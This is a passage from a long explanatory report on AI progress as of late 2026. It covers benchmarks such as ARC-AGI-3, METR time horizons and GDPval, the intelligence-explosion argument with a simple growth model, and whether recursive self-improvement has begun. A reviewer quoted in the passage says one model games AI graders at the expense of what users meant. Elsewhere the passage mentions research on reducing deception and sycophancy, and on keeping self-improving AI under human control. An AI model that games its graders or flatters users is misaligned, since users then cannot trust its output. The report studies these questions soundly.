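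The other problem, the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, is about when two spaces count as the same. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if their points can be matched one to one continuously, without tearing. A stricter standard requires the matching to be smooth too, with no creases, so that calculus works in both directions. In 1982 Michael Freedman proved that any four-dimensional space with certain basic features of a sphere matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously. The conjecture held that any such space must also match it smoothly.

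In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary one continuously but never smoothly. The usual way to prove that no smooth matching exists is to find a quantity that every smooth matching would preserve, then show that it differs between the two spaces. The model found two routes to such a proof, one of which has a Lean proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers a single counterexample, while the papers describe infinitely many.

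All six papers list OpenAI as their only author, according to 凤凰网's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix. But the route without a Lean proof uses "lasagna modules", a tool that the mathematician Kim Morrison had developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026), Morrison was delighted that the programme had succeeded and joked that this route might be "nonsense" without a Lean proof. Morrison then started writing a Lean proof and invited readers to use their own AIs to help.

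AI settled both problems after mathematicians had failed to do so for decades, though in one case it had a mathematician's guidance. But we can't learn much from famous successes about how often a model fails, since nobody publishes the failures. A fixed exam is better evidence of typical performance, and one such exam shows that the successes, at least in mathematics, are not flukes. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

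### Learning an unfamiliar game

Models have been trained on far more mathematics than any person has read, so a sceptic can attribute some of this to knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, designed to take knowledge out of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small turn-based games that contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

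The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The player has to work out by trial how the objects behave, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. The first level of each game is easy enough that random button-pressing sometimes wins it, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score rewards learning in few actions. If a good human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², with a limit on the bonus for using fewer actions than the human. An AI that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%, so a model could finish every game and still score badly. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

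Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the Foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. The Foundation's report that humans can solve all of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. For each level, *h* comes from a better-than-average player among those who finished. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%, so a model near 100% is performing well above the average tester.

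When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best models scored almost nothing. By November this had changed completely.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major model, quotes the November figures from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which reached 79% in the same month, according to another of his reviews, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

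The two columns differ in what the model retains between moves. Before each move, a model reasons privately at length, then gives a short reply containing its action and any notes to keep. The standard setup carries the notes forward and discards the reasoning. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh at every turn. The setup also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When they kept the reasoning and summarized older moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

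According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that using one standard setup, without any company's special settings, keeps comparisons fair. It later tested GPT-6 Astra both with and without such settings. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

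Memory mattered more than the amount of thinking. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result on the standard setup. TNW also admits that its own launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the setups were different. On the standard setup, the improvement was still enormous, from 7.8% to 62.7% in a little over a month.

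The Foundation had good reason to distrust special setups. In its early tests, researchers built software around Claude Opus 4.6 that raised the model's score on one game from zero to 97.1% but left it at zero on another. The researchers had put their own understanding of some games into the software, and that understanding did not carry over to the rest. But the adapted setup contains no hints about the games. It keeps a record of the model's own thoughts, as OpenAI's ordinary products do, so it seems the better guide to what customers are using. The standard setup is more useful for finding out how much a model depends on that record.

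Prior practice on similar puzzles is a more serious worry than the setup. The Foundation believes that AI companies trained their models, deliberately or not, on large numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, correctly used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the code or named the benchmark. The Foundation keeps most of the new games secret and made them unlike the public ones, but a company could still generate thousands of similar games for training. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that models can now learn a new game within minutes, but weaker evidence that they would learn a new job as easily.

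### How long a task can AI finish?

Most of the games take people only a few minutes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well models perform as tasks get longer. METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length is how long a skilled person would take, and the AI may be much faster or slower.

METR first times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software and research. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates its success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. In one simple version of the curve, a model with a horizon of *h* hours completes a task of *t* hours with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). Suppose that *h* is 8:

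| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

This imaginary model has a 50% horizon of one working day. Someone who needed it to succeed four times out of five could rely on it only for tasks of up to two hours. Even on one-hour tasks, it fails about once in nine attempts.

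METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. On its original set of tasks, METR (2026) had calculated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record and 165 days for models since 2023. The 165-day rate would give less than fivefold growth in a year.

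These numbers are less certain than they look. By January the best models could do nearly everything in METR's collection, so the few remaining hard tasks strongly influenced the result. The November update adds much longer tasks, but METR has to estimate how long some of them would take a person. The human timings also affect the results. A LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, defines the horizon differently, as the point where the model's success rate falls to the level of the human testers'. This gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of more than 800,000 years, but only 36 minutes if better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks. METR's own definition is much less sensitive to such assumptions, but a horizon of a "week" is still not a precise measurement.

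Most of the tasks also have to suit automatic scoring. METR's update included some that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. In one, they had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model may therefore be a poor choice for deciding what to program, even if it can finish a week of programming.

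### Tests of paid work

Employers care about judgement as well as programming, so several organisations have tested models on real work. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test with tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals supply tasks they have done in their jobs, such as writing a legal brief or making an engineering drawing. Other professionals then compare the model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. At launch the best model won or tied a little under half of these comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71%.

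The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. At launch, the best agent's work was judged acceptable on 2.5% of the projects.

Those launch results came from models of the same generation, so the gap may reflect differences between the tasks. GDPval gives the model a well-defined task with the necessary documents attached. A freelance project may require it to handle unusual file types, keep many parts consistent and notice when something looks wrong. But neither launch score fairly describes AI in December 2026. OpenAI didn't report a GDPval result when it released GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

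More recently, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gave six models tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong, 2026). None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch is one small employer with a particular kind of work, and output that misses its standard can still save somebody a lot of time. But Epoch's work involves research and writing on a computer, which ought to suit these models unusually well.

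Other tests show fast improvement from a low base. GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, in about 40 minutes each. OpenAI's previous model completed 65.7%, in about 75 minutes each. On GDPx, a newer set of work tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by a wide margin. The set includes a measure of whether the model behaves properly, for example by asking permission before acting and not leaking personal data. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on it, according to results from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Mowshowitz quotes. The previous best was 9.3%.

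Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. It is also good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is one reviewer's impression, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

### Why small error rates matter

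Some failures at work come from poor judgement, and others from ordinary mistakes that add up. An error rate of 2% sounds low, but it can ruin a long task. Suppose that a task has 50 steps, that each must go right, and that an agent has a 98% chance of success at every step regardless of what happened before. The chance of getting through two steps is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. After ten steps it is 82%, and after all fifty it is

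0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The agent finishes the task correctly about 36% of the time. If it succeeded at 96% of its steps, it would finish correctly 13% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finishing, it would need to succeed at about 99.8% of its steps.

Unlike in this calculation, an agent doing a real task can notice a mistake and go back. If the agent in the example caught and repaired nine out of every ten errors, only 0.2% of its steps would go permanently wrong, and its chance of finishing would rise from 36% to about 90%. But one error can also lead to others, as when a misunderstanding at the start spoils everything after it.

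The same technology can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still disappoint an employer, partly because proofs can be checked automatically and much office work can't. Lean, a proof checker, rejects every invalid step, so however many mistakes a model makes while writing a 17-million-line proof, none remain in the final version. Software tests give programmers a similar but less strict check. Market reports and research plans have no such checker, so an error may go unnoticed until a customer complains. Checkable answers also make reinforcement learning easier. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on their answers.

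People also make mistakes in long tasks. A fair comparison would give human workers the same fifty steps, and for most kinds of work nobody has done this. But employers have had a long time to learn where people go wrong and to set up checks for those mistakes. They have much less experience with AI systems that can do research-level mathematics and then misunderstand a simple request.

### Already general, or still jagged?

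People see the ARC-AGI-3 games on a screen, but models receive each frame as text that lists the colour of every cell, so their high scores don't show that they can see well. There is better evidence from an ordinary video game. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. Models can evidently see well enough for some long tasks, though one game is a narrow test of perception.

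Physical skill lags well behind mathematics and programming. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on Ember-0, a robotics benchmark, up from a previous best of 20%. Mowshowitz sees this as a sign that robotics is "quickly falling" to general-purpose AI. He may be right, but a 41% benchmark score is still far from a plumber's level of skill, and a robot can't undo a mistake such as dropping something.

Memory is harder to judge. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on the ten-ability test of 2025. The adapted setup on ARC-AGI-3 shows that good record-keeping can make up for much of this weakness, at least within one game. It doesn't show that a model gets better at a job over several months, as a new employee would, and the main tests of 2026 were not built to measure this.

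Even so, there is a respectable case that AI is already general. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described GPT-6 Astra as AGI. The model does research mathematics, writes software, operates a web browser and works out the rules of games it has never seen, and few people can do all of those well. Its weaknesses might matter less than they seem to, because we consider people intelligent even though they have weaknesses too and rely on notebooks, glasses and colleagues. The speed of change also supports this view, since a critic could cite ARC-AGI-3 in March as proof that AI could not learn, but could no longer do so by September.

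Gary Marcus replied to Brockman in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive and was pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had recommended for years. But he did not accept success on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, and wanted to know how robust the ability was. He predicted that the model would have "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks and do best where answers are easy to check.

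Tests over the next three months largely supported his view. METR found that models were weaker on tasks requiring judgement, and Epoch found that none could meet its standard for staff. "Still jagged" therefore seems the better description of the models people could use in December 2026. Brockman's view is easier to defend if AGI means flexible problem-solving on a computer than if it is defined by work, as in OpenAI's own charter.

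## What could carry AI past human ability, and what could stop it?

There is no obvious reason for machines to stop improving at human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, and its cells rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. Data centres can use far more power and space, and their chips run far faster. In the board game Go, programs quickly surpassed the best human players. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that first studied human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and in 2017 it beat the earlier program by 100 games to none. But Go programs can learn from the clear result of every game, and most intellectual work doesn't produce results that clear.

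Copying could also take AI past human ability, even if no single system were smarter than a person. The chips that train a model can afterwards run many copies of it. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave an example in a 2023 talk at Anthropic in which the chips could run the model 40 million times a second, with each run producing one small piece of text. If it took a thousand runs to match one second of a researcher's thought, the chips would do the work of 40,000 researchers, day and night. At the time, AI companies had only hundreds of people improving their best models.

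Sensemaker's *After AGI*, a commentary on a Google DeepMind report, mentions other advantages of digital minds. People could speed them up, pause and resume them, and let them share experience much faster than humans can talk. The DeepMind report counts a system as superintelligent only if it outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in almost every field. Many copies of an AI working together might do that even if no single copy were a genius. But the copies would also have the same blind spots, and today's models don't automatically pool what they learn.

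### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It contains the classic argument that AI would race past human ability soon after reaching it:

1. People will build an "ultraintelligent" machine, which far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
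2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on.

Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

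The first step is an assumption about the future, and the third follows from the first two. The argument is weakest between the fourth step and the conclusion, because "better" could mean only slightly better. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would be better than the last, but none would be more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires the improvements to stay large and arrive quickly, and Good's premises don't guarantee either.

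In another way the argument needs less than Good assumed, because a machine that was very good at AI research would be enough to start the process, even if it didn't surpass people at everything. That process is the recursive self-improvement that OpenAI is aiming for. Experts disagree about whether it has begun. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some observers see the growing use of AI inside AI companies as a sign that full automation of the research is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

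### Computing power, algorithms and data

AI improves when developers use more computing power, better algorithms or better data. Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of arithmetic that goes into training and running a model. Davidson cited estimates from Epoch AI that the compute behind the most powerful models was growing about fourfold a year. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Together, these two trends are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute every year.

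Developers also improve models they have already trained, for example with better prompts, extra training on a narrow task, or tools. Davidson found that one such improvement could help in a particular field as much as multiplying the training compute by five, and sometimes by more than twenty. He guessed that software improvements of all kinds had produced about half of recent progress.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Much of the rest may come from a few inventions whose benefits grow as training runs get larger. Either would make it harder for AI to improve itself. AI systems can't think up good data if it has to come from human experts, and an invention that helps only in huge training runs is of little use without more chips.

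But models can make some of their own data. A model can attempt thousands of mathematics problems, keep the answers that pass an automatic check, and train on those. This works much less well for business strategy, where nobody has an automatic check.

Chip factories take years to build, so the fastest version of Good's explosion would have to come mainly from better software. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

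### A simple growth model

A little mathematics shows what would have to be true for such an explosion to happen. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful research it can do on a fixed set of chips. Let *R* be the total amount of research that has gone into the software so far. The growth model assumes that

A = R^r

and that AI does the research at a rate proportional to *A*. The number *r* is the "returns" to research. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research makes the software four times as good. If *r* is 0.5, doubling the research makes it only about 1.4 times as good.

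For *A* to double, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of *A* therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the software is now twice as good and does research twice as fast, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the next few go like this:

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
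| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 1 year |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 2 years |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 4 years |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 8 years |
| Total time for ten doublings | 3.3 years | 10 years | 1,023 years |

Software quality grows exponentially if *r* = 1. With *r* = 0.5, it keeps growing, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so if the first takes one year, the tenth takes 512.

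With *r* = 2, the doublings get shorter so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a limited time:

1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 + … ≈ 3.4 years

Software can't become infinitely good, so the growth model must break down before then. The AI might run out of improvements to find, or have to wait for more chips. But if the model held for just ten doublings, the software would become about a thousand times as good.

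Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion. Davidson imagines one AI researcher that writes three papers in three months, which doubles the number of AI researchers its chips can run. If the next doubling takes four papers, research has become harder, but the two researchers finish in two months and progress speeds up, which he calls "foom". If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress "fizzles". The dividing line is six papers, which would take them three months again and corresponds to *r* = 1 in the growth model.

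### What is the value of r?

The best-known estimates of *r* come from Epoch AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compared software progress with the number of research papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimate of *r* was above 1 in all three fields, and highest for language models. But the estimates were so uncertain that, taken together, they were consistent with *r* being either above or below 1. Davidson had called earlier Epoch evidence on image recognition borderline, because the second doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the first.

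Ho and Whitfill also tried using OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models had improved about threefold a year. They gave compute about two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third. In the continuous growth rates that economists use, this gives

r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

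That is just below the threshold, but well within the margin of error.

Whether *r* is slightly above or below 1 matters less in the short run than talk of an explosion suggests. In the growth model, if the first doubling takes one year, ten doublings take about 6 years when *r* is 1.2 and about 25 years when it is 0.8. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement, which would be remarkable even over 25 years, though slow for the AI industry.

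The data behind these estimates are poor. Counting papers on language models misses ideas that came from elsewhere. For example, transformers, the networks behind most language models, use "residual connections", which owe much to computer vision. Counting one company's staff and chips leaves out the academic research that company uses. Ho and Whitfill think including academia would probably raise their estimate of *r*, because academic resources have grown more slowly. They also had only an average rate of software improvement, so they had to assume the rate was constant. Software with a detailed record of improvement is unusual, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out, and computer chess is one of the few examples.

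The growth model also has problems that better data wouldn't fix. Economists developed the original version for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a research workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years. The model also mostly treats better AI as if it were just more AI, even though a billion copies of GPT-2 would discover nothing and one researcher much cleverer than any human might discover a lot. Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much the larger budgets help. One reader of their essay suggested instead studying whether AI is overcoming particular obstacles, such as its need for so much data or its inability to keep learning on the job.

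### What could slow it down

The most serious obstacle is probably compute for experiments. Researchers rarely know in advance whether an idea will work, so they train models to find out. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips raises research output by only about 26%, since 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26. This divides the effective value of *r* by three and puts all their central estimates below 1. The OpenAI estimate falls from 0.96 to about 0.32, and each doubling then takes more than four times as long as the last.

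If researchers and chips can't replace each other even to that extent, the supply of compute limits how fast AI can progress, whatever the value of *r*. AI would still improve as companies bought more chips, but the explosion would not happen.

Davidson thinks this is the strongest objection, but not a decisive one. Millions of AI researchers could get more out of each experiment by catching bugs before it starts, stopping it as soon as the answer is clear and studying the results for longer. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools. Nobody knows how much this would help, because few scientific fields have received a huge increase in brainpower while their other resources stayed the same.

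Training a new model from scratch may also take months, which would seem to limit how often AI could improve itself. Davidson argues that a company making very fast progress would accept shorter training runs. If new algorithms made training 10,000 times as efficient, cutting the run from three months to one would reduce that gain by a factor of three, to more than 3,000-fold, and the company could start on the next model two months earlier.

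Some work may stay with people, because AI can't do it or because companies and governments won't let it. Even a small amount would matter. Suppose that a research project takes 100 days and that people must do 20 days of the work at their usual speed. If AI did the other 80 days' work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the whole could speed up at most fivefold. In general, if AI does 80% of the work *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

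1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s)

This is about 3.6 when *s* is 10 and 4.8 when *s* is 100. Computer engineers call the rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used a version of it in 1967 to argue that adding processors helps less than people expect. The 20% could shrink, however, because a company in this position would have good reason to reorganise the work so that people had less of it to do.

Forethought, a research organisation, tries to allow for many of these obstacles in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulates progress with the amount of compute held constant. The simulations start from AI that can do all AI research. Forethought finds that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as in the recent past and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a major change in methods. Three years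 of progress here means six years' worth of software improvements, because software also has to make up for the chips that would normally have been added. Forethought warns against trusting the exact numbers.

Governments could also slow AI research deliberately. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use, for example, 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave little for making AI more capable. Alternatively, governments could allow only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. That would slow companies most if AI self-improvement turned out to be fast, so people who doubt that it will be fast should have less reason to object.

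### Has self-improvement started?

Anthropic warned in June 2026 that models might soon begin building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). It asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. By the autumn, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, but Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of what this has achieved.

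Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on one of its Gemini 4 models, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. AI was automating parts of the work, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind's internal measure of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company put down to more compute and investment.

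DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI systems now help to design new models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find bugs (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models.

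These accounts could both be true. AI can contribute a great deal to building a model without making the whole process much faster, particularly if people still have to review most of the changes. Something may also have changed between October and late November. The purpose of each statement may matter too, since a safety report is more reassuring if it finds no acceleration, while an interview about a run of successful products is a natural place to praise the company's methods.

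Kavukcuoglu also credited self-improvement with speeding up releases, and Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. But those models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so releasing them close together doesn't show that AI was getting smarter faster. The steady trend in the October report is better evidence of how fast AI was improving, although it is older.

The public record gives some support to the report. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for signs that AI had sped up discovery in several fields and found the clearest ones in software security. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 vulnerabilities by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. Mathematics had also sped up somewhat, even before the Riemann proof.

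METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running efforts to make software more efficient, including a chess engine, file compression and a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI had contributed five improvements to the language-model competition, but these accounted for a fairly small share of its progress. A software intelligence explosion would have to show up in algorithmic progress of this kind.

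METR was puzzled by this and suggested several explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than on using it to find better algorithms, or AI may be worse at the second task. Companies may also be keeping their best discoveries secret. Anthropic has deliberately limited how much its public models help with developing frontier AI, so outsiders can't easily reproduce what happens inside the company.

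One discovery that Google did publish shows how a real improvement can have a small effect. In 2025 its AlphaEvolve system made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. That code must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even reducing its running time to zero would have shortened training by only about 5%.

### Doing research and choosing it

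Two experiments from August 2026 suggest which parts of research AI can already do. In one, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), AI agents at Anthropic worked as alignment researchers. They looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each behaviour could be measured, so the agents could try something, check the score and try again.

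Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement instead. In *TASTE*, models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picked the better of each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Coin tosses would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Newer models did no better in November, when two scored close to chance and one scored below it, according to Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026).

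Experts can be wrong about which proposals are good, so a model that disagrees with them might occasionally be right. But even a model with better judgement than the experts should agree with them more often than it would by chance.

AI research may be easier to automate than most science because researchers can score so much of it, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text, how fast it runs and how many problems it solves. AI could therefore become very good at making existing methods more efficient while people still choose the larger questions. This might last a long time, or it might end as soon as someone finds a good way to train AI to judge which questions are worth pursuing. Until then, choosing questions would be one of the human tasks that limit the overall speed-up.

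### Are current methods missing something essential?

Several prominent researchers think that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however much developers improve them. If these researchers are right, AI that is very good at refining such models could keep improving them without ever reaching that level.

The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun has argued for years that text contains too little information about how the world works. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the eyes send the brain roughly 20 megabytes a second, for a total of about 10^15 bytes. That is around fifty times as much data as the text used to train the largest models of 2024. LeCun wants machines to learn mostly from video and similar data, build an internal model of how the world behaves, and plan by using it to predict the results of their actions.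 The model would predict the important features of what happens next, not every pixel or word.

The comparison relies on bytes, which are a crude measure of what there is to learn. Much of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. Blind children also grow up to be intelligent, so most of those bytes can't be essential.

Some of LeCun's predictions have failed. In a 2022 podcast he gave the example that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He believed no text explained anything so obvious, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. By 2023 GPT-4 could easily answer questions like this. LeCun could fairly reply that describing an event is easier than predicting it from a camera, but he had predicted that models would not learn the fact at all.

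He also argued that long answers were bound to go wrong, because a language model writes one piece of text at a time and each piece might contain a mistake. Small error rates do add up over a long task, but only if the mistakes go uncorrected. Today's reasoning models correct themselves constantly, and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines. The argument still partly holds where neither the model nor anyone else can detect a mistake.

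Other criticisms have aged just as badly. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by METR, said that models that had memorised nearly every known fact "haven't, as far as I know, made a single new discovery". This was reasonable at the time but clearly out of date little more than a year later. Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, shortly before several years of very fast progress.

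Marcus was closer to the truth about the remedy. He had long argued that neural networks needed help from systems that follow explicit logical rules, and the Riemann proof depended on one, the proof checker Lean. Reinforcement learning has also changed language models greatly since LeCun first criticised them. The sceptics were therefore partly right that predicting text would not be enough, but developers have so far supplied much of what was missing by adding to language models. LeCun had expected them to have to start again with something else.

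The criticism of language models that has held up best is that they don't learn from experience as they work. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that this made them a dead end. Most models in use still have weights that don't change as they work, and keeping notes only partly makes up for this. LeCun's emphasis on the physical world also looks sound, since AI is still much worse at controlling robots than at mathematics and programming, although robots are improving.

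François Chollet, who created the first ARC puzzles, argued against an intelligence explosion in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that science already improves its own tools, such as the computers that help scientists design better computers. Yet science as a whole has not exploded, because each field gets harder as it advances and its researchers find it harder to keep up with one another. This is good evidence that self-improvement doesn't have to lead to an explosion. But a discovery that makes AI more efficient lets the same chips run more AI researchers, whereas a discovery in physics doesn't create more physicists. Chollet's comparison is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen once AI did most of the research.

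If language models do lack something essential, AI might help to find it. But somebody has to judge beforehand which unproven idea deserves years of work and a large share of the chips, and good scores on existing tests won't settle that. On *TASTE*, the newest models did no better than chance at such judgements.

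## When do experts expect it, and how good are their forecasts?

Published forecasts of when AI will match people range from 2027 to 2116. Some come from surveys of thousands of researchers, and some from a standing panel that answers new questions every few months. Other forecasters extend a measured trend, or write a detailed scenario and later compare it with events. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they are also often predicting different events.

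### What AI researchers expect

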